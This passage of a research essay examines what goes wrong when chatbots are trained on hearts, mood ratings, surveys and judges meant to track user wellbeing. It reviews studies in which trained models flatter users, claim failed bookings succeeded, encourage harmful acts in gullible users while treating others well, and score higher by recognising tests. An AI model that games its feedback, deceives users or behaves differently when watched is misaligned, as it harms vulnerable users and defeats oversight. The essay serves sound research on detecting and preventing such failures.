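The gain in hearts was statistically significant for both weights, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 19 to 37 percent for the heavier weight and 1 to 19 percent for the lighter one. The absolute gain was small, since a 28 percent increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

Users often leave a heart when a chat ends well, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to have one. In the original chats, a satisfying conversation led to a friendly goodbye, which users then marked with a heart. Training increased the goodbyes directly, which makes this an intermediary intervention. In one example, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the heavier weight said goodbye repeatedly.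 Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes can't explain much of the gain. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points. If each additional goodbye had received hearts at twice the average rate, hearts would have risen by only about 2 percent, but they rose by 28 percent. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Han and colleagues found that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

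The live test counted hearts and didn't measure whether the cheerful tone did users any good, which matters more. In another of the paper's examples, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline reply offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted score ends by reassuring the user that tough times are temporary and offering a list of resources. The list might help some people more than the question would, but others might have needed to talk.

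Han and colleagues report that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet putting more weight on hearts lowered the helpfulness score. They explain that a model has a limited optimization budget, so optimizing more for hearts leaves less of it for helpfulness. That explanation doesn't require a causal failure, and the score came from a reward model rather than from users. Still, a provider relying on the correlation would have expected helpfulness to rise.

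This failure began under fairly mild pressure. The training used best-of-4 selection with a penalty on KL divergence. The version with a weight of 0.1 showed about 60 percent of the eventual rise in goodbyes but only a third of the rise in hearts. The researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes in that version and considered it a healthy balance. They suggest that future training should reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would exclude most unwarranted goodbyes. It would be less effective at excluding cheerful replies that are helpful when judged on a single turn but make no difference a month later.

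### When people prefer the reply that serves them worse

Researchers can test whether satisfaction and wellbeing move together by randomly assigning people different replies and measuring both. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments close to this design, with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

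People who talked to the endorsing version rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and their own likelihood of returning 0.61 points higher. They also felt more in the right, by 1.03 points, and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. The endorsing reply reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points in one experiment and 1.04 in the other.

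People were randomly assigned to a version, so the personalities of those who like flattery can't explain these results. A provider that trained on the quality ratings would select for replies that make people less willing to mend a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues also matched the endorsing chatbot's rate of endorsement to that of leading commercial systems, so it was not an extreme case.

It is less certain what these findings imply about wellbeing. The researchers asked about intentions right after the chat and didn't follow up on whether people apologized or were glad they had. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes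 from flattery doing harm rather than criticism doing good.

One of the experiments also varied tone, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship. This suggests that exclamation marks alone may be fairly harmless in Meta's assistant, and that a provider should worry more about what a cheerful reply endorses.

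### Mood after the chat and wellbeing weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, had a representative British sample of 2,302 people chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups. Eight discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth, the control group, talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants came back to answer the same ten questionnaires, which the researchers combined into one wellbeing score.

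Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had talked about hobbies (95 percent interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points (−0.07 to 0.04). A chatbot trained on mood at the end of a chat would therefore be rewarded for steering people from their problems to their hobbies, even though they would be about as well off weeks later if it hadn't.

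People in the eight advice groups were also randomly assigned a chatbot that either had or lacked their demographic details and questionnaire answers. This information raised the share of people who said they had followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 points. But even the personalized advice did no better than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think personalization probably offset some of the harm of dwelling on a problem.

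Other findings from the same trial are only correlational. By the follow-up, people who followed the chatbot's advice had gained 0.11 points more than people who didn't. The gap was at least as large in the control group, at 0.17 points, where the advice was about hobbies. Someone ready to make changes may follow advice and also feel better for other reasons, and someone eager to please the researchers may report both. The 0.11-point gap is therefore a weak reason for a provider to train on whether users follow advice.

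The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from following advice, though. Discussing a problem raised the share of people who followed advice from 59.5 to 75.6 percent. If following advice caused a gain of 0.11 points, the extra followers would raise their groups' average by only about 0.02 points, which is well inside the interval. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of chat may have helped or harmed people equally. And it tested a single session with a prompted model, which can't show what months of advice from a chatbot trained on wellbeing would do.

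The evidence that people followed the advice was self-reported. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed decisions with real money at stake. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without discussing it. They judged the chatbots to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. Giving to charity isn't a measure of wellbeing, but a provider that used ratings of trust or persuasiveness to estimate its chatbot's influence on these participants would have been misled.

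### Heavy use and loneliness

Providers can record usage without surveying users, which makes heavy use a tempting indicator that someone is doing badly. The best-known evidence comes from a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

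The randomized comparisons showed no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. That finding is correlational, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a breakup, may cause both loneliness and heavy use.

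Rewarding a chatbot for low use would help lonely users if heavy use causes their loneliness. If loneliness causes the heavy use instead, training could reduce the hours, perhaps by making the chatbot cold, and leave people just as lonely.

The lack of significant effects also doesn't rule out small ones. If the researchers divided participants equally, about 327 people used each of the three modes. Comparing two groups of that size gives 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. An effect of about 0.11 standard deviations would matter a great deal across a few hundred million users.

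To find out how chatbot use affects people, researchers have to change how much they use it. They can encourage a random half of participants to use a chatbot more and compare the two halves. Suppose the encouragement adds 10 minutes of use a day on average and raises loneliness by 0.1 points. If the encouragement affects loneliness only through use, each extra daily minute adds 0.01 points. A small exploratory study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, compared 89 people encouraged to use commercial chatbots for social and emotional conversations with 60 who carried on as usual. Even with random assignment, a comparison of groups that size could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and the study's five weeks is a short time for someone's friendships to change.

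Repeated use can also raise ratings whatever the chatbot does. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a survey, and one had no personal information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by 0.15 points (about 0.19 standard deviations), and also found it more competent and useful. The increases were about the same for all three versions.

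Personalization, the part the researchers randomized, had no significant effect on closeness or on regret about sharing information. In the first session, it made people less ready to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations when the chatbot had memory and 0.41 when it had a profile, although readiness rose in every group over the week. By the end, people whose chatbot had a profile were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot had no personal information.

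Everyone used a chatbot every day, so the rise in closeness and usefulness over the week isn't a randomized comparison. Akbulut and colleagues also analyzed only people who completed all five sessions, and about one in ten had dropped out after the first, possibly those who liked the chatbot least. The study didn't measure general wellbeing. It did measure self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to cope, and personalization made no difference to it. If a provider sees usefulness ratings rise day after day, this study gives it no grounds to conclude that its chatbot is doing people more and more good.

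### Response shift

The version without personal information is the most puzzling case. It stored nothing from one day to the next, so it couldn't have improved by using information about the user, and participants rated its replies as no more appropriate on the fifth day than on the first. Yet they found it more competent and useful. Participants may have learned to ask better questions, or some of the daily topics may have suited the chatbot better. They may also have begun to judge it by a different standard.

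Researchers who study patients' quality of life call such a change response shift. A person's rating moves because their standard has moved, or because they now care about different things, while the condition they are rating stays the same. In the simplest model, the rating is the person's condition minus their standard:

M = G − S

where S is what the person expects of a good life. A chatbot can raise M by improving G or by lowering S.

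Suppose a user scores 20 on the Satisfaction with Life Scale in March. A chatbot then convinces them that most couples hardly talk and most jobs are dull, and in June they score 23. To check for response shift, a researcher can use the then-test, which asks them in June to rate their life in March again by their present standard. If they now give March a 23 as well, the whole 3-point gain is response shift. The method relies on people remembering how things were, and people who want to see progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

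The score can also fall when a conversation helps. With the chatbot's help, another user realizes that their partner treats them badly. They now judge by a higher standard, so their score falls from 20 to 17, just as they begin to change their situation. Training on the survey would reward the first conversation and penalize this one.

Whether the first user has gained anything depends partly on what wellbeing is. If a good life consists in being satisfied with one's life, someone who comes to accept a dull job is better off, and most people would say the same of a patient who comes to terms with an incurable illness. If a good life also requires friendship or achievement, only the rating has improved. Frey and Stutzer imagine a government that exploits the same ambiguity by lowering people's aspirations to raise its happiness index. If training favors replies because they lower expectations,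 the rating rises through influence on the rater, and the failure is adversarial. But standards can also change as a side effect of using the chatbot, without anyone having rewarded that change.

The DeepMind study suggests that some attitudes can change within a week. After five days, participants agreed more strongly that it was acceptable for people to share intimate information with chatbots (by 0.74 points) and to seek friendship from them (by 0.47 points). These are standards for chatbots rather than for life as a whole, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Still, if users similarly come to expect less of human company, they could report less loneliness without seeing anyone new.

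### Randomized holdout groups

Supporters of training on wellbeing measures can answer much of this by pointing out that a provider can test the causal link. It can randomly assign a small share of users to spend a year on a version trained without the wellbeing objective, then survey both groups. Lonely people, motivated people and people who like to please will be about equally common in each, so a difference between the groups reflects the training.

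A large provider has enough users to do this. With 3 million users, a holdout group of 1 percent has 30,000 people. If a fifth of them answer the survey and the comparison group is much larger, the provider can detect a difference of about 0.23 points on the Satisfaction with Life Scale with 80 percent power. If it also surveyed the same people at the start, and their scores over the year correlated at 0.82, as scores did over two months in Diener's study, it could detect a difference of about 0.13 points. That is precise enough to find any effect that would justify training on the measure.

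The survey has to include people who stop using the chatbot. Otherwise a version that drives unhappy users away would seem to make its users happier. Luettgau and colleagues kept 95 percent of their participants. To encourage them to return, they paid £18 an hour for the follow-up, compared with at least £12 for the first session. A provider that sends an optional survey can expect to lose far more participants, and may lose more from one version than from the other.

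Randomization doesn't remove response shift, because a changed standard is itself an effect of the chatbot. To detect it, the provider can ask both groups to rate the same short description of a fictional person's life. If users of the trained version rate both their own lives and the fictional life one point higher than the holdout group, the difference probably comes from a lower standard, not from better lives. The provider can also ask questions that depend less on standards, such as how often people saw a friend last week.

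A good result also applies only to the version that the provider tested. Suppose three versions each raise hearts by 10 percent, one by giving more accurate answers, one by being more cheerful and one by saying goodbye more often. Their effects on wellbeing could be quite different, so the provider can't use a single number to convert hearts into wellbeing. If the current version raises hearts through accurate answers, the holdout comparison will show a good result. The next round of training could then produce a version that raises hearts by saying goodbye more often, and the provider would have to wait months for another comparison.

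A provider can randomize earlier, when it collects training data. The value model that Anderson and colleagues propose, if trained on ordinary logs, might learn that users who express gratitude tend to do well, and the chatbot would then learn to elicit thanks. If the provider instead assigns replies at random, it can train the value model on the difference a reply makes. But detecting an effect as small as 0.2 points would take answers from a separate group of about 16,000 people for each kind of reply. A provider could manage that for a few broad choices, such as whether to end a difficult conversation with a question or a goodbye, but not for the millions of separate replies it scores in training.

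## Adversarial failure: when the model influences the measurement

A provider can use a holdout experiment to measure how much its chatbot changes people's survey answers. But the answers alone don't show whether the chatbot improved people's lives or only changed how they fill in surveys. A more capable model may be better at both, which raises the question of whether it could steer any wellbeing measure a provider might choose.

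### Tracing the paths from a reply to a score

Before training, a provider can trace every causal path from a reply to the recorded score and mark the paths that bypass wellbeing. This test builds on research into reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines as inappropriate influence on the process that produces a system's reward. In one form, feedback tampering, the system influences the human feedback that trains its reward function.

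The running example is a grid on which an agent should carry diamonds to a goal area. By mistake, the reward function gives points for rocks and deducts points for diamonds. If the agent walks to the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. On other squares, the agent can change the rewards itself. An agent that only maximizes reward makes both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects everything.

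Everitt and colleagues draw such situations as diagrams, with an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. An agent gains from tampering only if it can tamper and doing so raises the reward. So if the diagram has no path of arrows from an action, through whatever the agent would tamper with, to the reward, even an extremely capable agent gains nothing by tampering. But a path doesn't mean that tampering will happen, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another.

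A provider wants the chatbot's replies to raise the wellbeing score by improving the user's wellbeing, but replies can also change the score by affecting the user's answers in other ways. A user who is cheerful when the survey arrives may rate their whole life higher. Someone who wrongly believes that the chatbot solved a problem may report progress. The chatbot may also influence which users answer the survey. And if it asks the questions, summarizes the conversation or writes the memory notes that a grader later reads, it can change the score without changing anything about the user.

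All five measures have paths of this kind. Some are fairly easy to cut:

| Measure | A path that bypasses wellbeing | A way to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | The user believes a false claim about what the chatbot has done | Show users a log of the chatbot's actions |
| Mood at the end of a chat | The chatbot words the question so that a low answer seems rude | Ask through a fixed form outside the chat |
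| Model judge | The judge grades a flattering summary that the chatbot wrote | Give the judge the full conversation |
| Survey some weeks later | Unhappy users don't answer | Choose whom to survey in advance and follow up with all of them |
| Signs of reliance | The chatbot changes the subject when users mention lost sleep | Ask a sample of users directly about their sleep |

Even with these fixes, the chatbot can influence the measurement in other ways. A judge that grades the full conversation still reads text the chatbot wrote, and that text can sway the grade.

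A chatbot can raise the average wellbeing score considerably by affecting who answers the survey. Suppose half of users would rate their lives at 8 and half at 4, and a fifth of each group answers. The average is 6. If the chatbot's replies halve the response rate among the unhappy users, the average rises to 6.7, though nobody is better off. Whether training rewards this depends on how the provider treats missing answers. If the provider leaves them out or fills in the average, training rewards the chatbot whenever an unhappy user doesn't answer. Counting them as the lowest possible score instead rewards the chatbot for getting everyone to answer, perhaps by nagging.

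When the provider trains a chatbot on a reward model's predictions, no real person reads the replies it tries out, so they can't influence anyone. But the reward model learned from people whom earlier replies did influence. If pleading led to high ratings in the old logs, the reward model will predict high ratings for pleading, and training will produce more of it. Everitt and colleagues model systems that act and learn in the same environment, but they expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training on stored data.

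### When the chatbot changes the user's standards

In the grid, the diamonds are separate from the rule that assigns reward for them. In a wellbeing survey, the provider wants to improve the user's life, but the user scores that life, and a chatbot can affect both the user's life and the judgment behind the score.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem formally. Each person has a cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a reward function R_θ, which describes how someone in that state evaluates the AI's actions. Those actions can change θ, so the objective's designer has to decide which version of the person should evaluate them.

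In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now rates this at −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, and a believer rates each exposure at +100. The total depends on who judges:

| Who judges | One exposure | Two exposures | Three exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 |
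| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |

A mood rating after every chat resembles the first row, where influencing Bob raises the score only from the third exposure on. A survey some weeks later resembles the second row, where influencing him raises the score immediately, because the chatbot has already changed the person who answers. Carroll and colleagues call this second objective a carte blanche for influence. They see ordinary preference training as similar, since raters judge a reply after it may have persuaded them.

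Judging the chatbot by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but this approach can also trap people in harmful ways of thinking. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on that user's initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Changing how far ahead the model is trained to optimize doesn't reliably help either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but it also leaves out delayed harms. For example, clickbait gets the next click but erodes the user's trust later, so only training with a longer horizon would penalize it.

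The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action. Its own most careful proposal allows the AI to influence a person only if every version of that person the AI could bring about would prefer this influence to having no AI. This condition is demanding for a wellbeing chatbot, because helping people often means changing how they see their lives. The paper's examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are.

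### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when some users reward bad replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and built four settings:

- **Therapy:** users describe a harmful desire, such as taking a drug, and like replies that encourage it.
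- **Booking:** users ask for a ticket, but the booking tool always fails, and they can't see this.
- **Advice:** users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they do, they have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation higher.
- **Politics:** users ask about contested issues and like replies that agree with them.

A language model played the users and rated the replies. According to the team's forum post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations in each round, marked the top-rated sixteenth with a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth with a thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on those labels. They repeated this with each updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. For comparison, a round that only restricted a chatbot to its top-rated sixteenth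 of conversations would add log 16, or 2.8 nats, of KL divergence.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk users out of the trip. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and many more users took the harmful step. The political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

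Williams and colleagues group all this under "feedback gaming", but only the booking case is clearly adversarial in the narrower sense, where the chatbot changes what users report while their condition stays the same. The user has no ticket either way, but gives a better rating when the chatbot lies about the booking. In the therapy setting, the user really does like the encouragement, so the rating is accurate, but the encouragement doesn't benefit them. This difference affects the remedy, because a log of the chatbot's actions would expose the false booking but wouldn't help someone who wants to hear that relapsing is fine.

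The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone rewards bad replies. In the therapy setting, they described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and others as independent, and had only the gullible ones reward encouragement of harmful behavior. Even when these users made up just 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could also do this when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, by using other cues in the text.

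According to the forum post, the chatbot treated susceptible users almost equally badly whatever their share of all users. The team suspects that the number of examples matters more than the share. If so, a large provider is more exposed to this problem than a small one. Among 3 million users, 2 percent is 60,000 people and 0.1 percent is 3,000.

### Safety data and judge filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety data into every round of training, up to three quarters of the training data. This reduced the harm a little in some settings and hardly at all in others. But it improved the chatbots' scores on safety benchmarks, so a provider that relied on those scores could have concluded the remedy had worked.

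They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. Filtering often helped, but no version clearly did best.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. Among the conversations that passed, slightly more indulgent replies earned better ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from that pattern. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation. Removing the worst examples therefore isn't enough if the ratings of the remaining ones still favor more indulgent replies.

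In the booking setting, the filter caught the lies, and the chatbot stopped telling them. It learned instead to ask users whether they really wanted to travel, and the filter let most of these questions through. The provider had blocked the path through a false belief about the booking, but training led the chatbot to another path through the user's wish to travel. This is a good reason to list all the paths before blocking any of them.

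### How averages hide harm to a few users

Suppose 2 percent of users rate their chats at 7, and a chatbot raises these ratings to 10 by telling them what they want to hear. The average across all users rises by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting this change with 80 percent power takes about 17,400 people in each group. A provider with millions of users could run that test, but the result would look like a small improvement.

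A perfect measure of wellbeing wouldn't solve this. Suppose these users' wellbeing falls from 5 to 2, while everyone else's rises by 0.1. The average still rises by about 0.04 points (0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 3), so a provider that looked only at the average would release this version.

Counting the people who are doing badly works much better. If 1 percent of users ordinarily score 2 or lower, and the susceptible 2 percent fall to that level, that share roughly triples. Detecting this takes about 780 people in each group, and the provider doesn't need to know in advance who is susceptible. But this only works if those users answer the survey, and people in trouble may be the least likely to answer.

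General benchmarks can also miss the harm. On tests of sycophancy and toxicity, chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before that training. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. The benchmarks contain none of the cues that trigger the behavior, so to find it, a provider would have to test its chatbot with the profiles or stored memories of users who might be susceptible. In a discussion below the forum post, the team expected such tests to catch some of the harmful behavior but probably not all of it.

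### What simulated users can and can't show

The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad replies, so the experiments show that training can find and exploit such users, but not how many real people would reward the same replies. They also can't show whether the cues that identify a gullible character in a short description would identify a gullible real person. Because simulated users exist only during the conversation, the experiments can't measure later consequences, such as arriving at the airport without a ticket, or a user's wellbeing a month later.

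Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. This seems reasonable, since people like flattery and can't see everything a chatbot does. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found in a study with real evaluators that preference training can teach models to convince people that wrong answers are right. That study used factual questions and programming tasks, so it supports the general mechanism better than it supports the therapy result.

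*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the targeting with a different model and training method. It used the simulated users from RLVER, Tencent's project that trains on simulated mood. When the chatbot could see each user's goal during training, it learned to excuse users who wanted validation. At least 96 percent of the time, it told them they had done nothing wrong, whether or not they had. It became more critical of other users. When the goals were hidden, it became more lenient with everyone. The result supports the earlier finding, although the users were again simulated.

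Wang and colleagues chose a simulated user for RLVER partly to avoid reward hacking, because its emotion scores are deterministic and come with readable reasons. This makes it easier for researchers to notice a problem, but even a fully reproducible score can depend on the wrong things. The simulated user is still a language model responding to the chatbot's words, so the chatbot can still influence the measurement.

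*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots from the project on more difficult simulated users, who gaslight the chatbot, escalate conflicts or demand unconditional validation. The test covered 480 conversations across eight conditions. A trained chatbot that reasons before replying reached a final mood score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. It also detected users' hidden intentions 47 percent more often. But the two models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well a chatbot tracks the user's emotional state.

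One explanation is that the chatbot learned replies that raise this kind of simulated user's score without getting better at following how the user feels. The improvement in detecting hidden intentions is some evidence against that. The null result is also weak evidence, because if the conversations were split equally, each condition had 60, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. S K and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of simulators. The users were the adversaries in their audit, so the audit doesn't directly test whether the chatbot manipulates its raters.

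### Whether the model has to intend it

The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments could learn to influence their ratings without a plan. The training method sampled replies at random and reinforced those with high ratings. If a chatbot occasionally claims that a failed booking succeeded and users rate the claim highly, training makes the claim more common. Everitt and colleagues likewise define a reason to tamper by what an action can cause, without assuming that the system understands it.

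A provider that searches a chatbot's written reasoning for bad intentions may therefore miss the problem. When the researchers had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the prompt included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the chatbot still reasoned that taking it was in the user's interest. Openly exploitative reasoning was rare. The researchers had not trained the chatbot on written reasoning, and they caution that it may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

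Intent could still affect which strategies a model finds. Training on random samples can only reinforce what a chatbot happens to try, and it would rarely try a strategy that takes weeks. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. This probably reflects the limits of their 2024 method. A model that understood how the provider measured wellbeing could deliberately choose a strategy it had never tried, so finding no harm under simple selection is only limited reassurance about a more capable model.

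### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested can raise its score without deceiving the judge, by behaving better in the conversations that the judge sees. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment. OpenAI names such awareness in its GPT-6 Astra system card as a limit on what its alignment tests show.

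Researchers mostly count how often models write that they are being tested, which makes it hard to tell how often models recognize tests. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might just mention them less often.

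Suppose a chatbot gives good replies in 99 percent of the conversations it recognizes as tests and 90 percent of all others. If it recognizes 16 percent of the test conversations, it scores 91.4 percent. If a new version recognizes half of them, it scores 94.5 percent, even though real users get the same replies as before. Judge scores from two versions are therefore comparable only if the versions recognize tests about equally often. A provider can avoid much of this problem by grading a random sample of real conversations, with users' consent, since these contain no signs of a test.

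Using real conversations doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates training against an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The share of accepted answers kept rising while the share of correct ones eventually fell, and the training record alone couldn't reveal the decline. Auditing more of the wrongly accepted answers reduced the problem. For a wellbeing judge, an audit would check how people fared after conversations the judge graded highly.

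### Whether delayed and independent measures are harder to influence

Supporters of wellbeing objectives can reply that a chatbot has little control over a survey that someone else sends weeks later. The path test supports this reply for only some paths.

Independent collection works best at preventing influence through the material that the chatbot handles. If a research institute sends a fixed questionnaire and stores the answers where the chatbot can't reach them, the chatbot can't influence the measurement through its own questions, summaries or memory notes, however capable it is.

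Delaying the survey reduces the effect of a chat's mood lift on the answers, at least for occasional users. If a chat lifts someone's mood by one point and half of the lift fades each day, less than a thousandth of a point remains after two weeks. But a daily user gets a new lift before the old one has faded, so their mood stays at least one point above its usual level. Moving the survey date won't help with that user, and anyone who thinks wellbeing consists of feeling good may regard the daily lift as a real benefit.

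False beliefs about the chatbot fade only if something corrects them. The traveler without a ticket finds out at the airport, but someone who wrongly believes the chatbot saved their marriage may believe it for years. Such beliefs affect the answers less when a questionnaire asks about sleep, friends and work without mentioning the chatbot. People also have less reason to inflate their answers out of kindness to the chatbot.

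If the chatbot affects who answers a survey, delaying the survey can make the bias worse, because more people drop out over time. An independent team can limit this by drawing its sample before the conversations take place, paying people to respond and reporting how many didn't. The sample should be hidden from the chatbot, which could otherwise treat those users differently, just as it could behave better in a test.

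Neither remedy does much to correct for changed standards. The chatbot has still influenced the person who answers, as in the second row of Bob's table, and a longer delay allows more time for influence. Everitt and colleagues describe a possible solution, in which the system optimizes the reward function that people would have had if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. A provider could approximate this by asking people who have only used the base model to rate descriptions of users' circumstances. The new training would not have affected these raters' standards, but the descriptions would probably come from the users, whose beliefs could still affect the score.

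Outside raters are also harder to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will grade it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. It can, however, adapt to each user.

A delayed survey offers much less protection if the provider trains the chatbot on a value model's predictions of the answers, because the chatbot can raise a prediction without affecting what anyone reports weeks later. Even a perfectly independent survey can't prevent this during training. The provider can detect the gap afterwards by continuing to collect real answers and comparing them with the predictions, particularly for the conversations the value model rated highest.

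## Which failures can be predicted before training

Providers can foresee some failures and change the reward before training, which makes limited training on wellbeing measures easier to defend. Comparing a value model's predictions with real survey answers reveals a failure only after training has caused it, when users may already have spent weeks with the resulting model. Before training, a provider has the base model, the reward model and a log of conversations, so it can generate and score as many replies as it likes.

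### Checks on the measure and the reward model

The simplest forecast is how much of a rising score will be error, which can be calculated from the measure's reliability. The reliability given earlier for mood at the end of a chat was 0.06, so a reply that scores 10 points above average on one rating can be expected to improve mood by only 0.6 points. This estimate doesn't account for biases that raters share.

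The provider can look for extreme scores, although it can't measure the tails of the error without knowing outcomes. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 drafts will typically score about 0.7 standard deviations above the best of 100. If the difference is several standard deviations, someone should read the top replies before a model trains on them.

A provider can also find out which features of a reply raise its score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates and tests explanations for a reward model's preferences. From only 50 scored pairs of replies, it identified six features that training might exploit, including redundant elaboration and polished language. A more direct test is to delete a feature and score the reply again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, did this with 18,537 replies. Deleting headers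 and bold type lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. Testing features one at a time can therefore understate how much a style raises the score.

Meta's project on heart reactions shows how useful it can be to check a reward model before training. Han and colleagues first made sure that their reward model's scores had little correlation with length, and the length of replies then changed by no more than 2 percent in training. They also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, that it sometimes penalized justified refusals, and that the replies it scored highest were often warm farewells. After training, replies were warmer and contained more goodbyes, and the safety score had fallen. The evidence was available before the chatbot changed, but Han and colleagues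 didn't publish forecasts in advance, so this isn't a test of whether they could predict the changes.

A reward model can do well on all these checks and still fail in training. To predict how training will change the chatbot's behavior, the provider has to consider the reward model and the base model together.

### How a reward gap gives the direction of drift

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive such a prediction for sycophancy. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on people's preferences.) They start from the standard objective, which maximizes reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. The ideal solution gives each reply y the probability

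π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(b·s(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the reply's probability under the base model, s(y) is its reward score, and b is the optimization pressure, which is higher when the KL penalty is weaker. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training thus changes how often the model writes replies it could already write, favoring those with higher scores.

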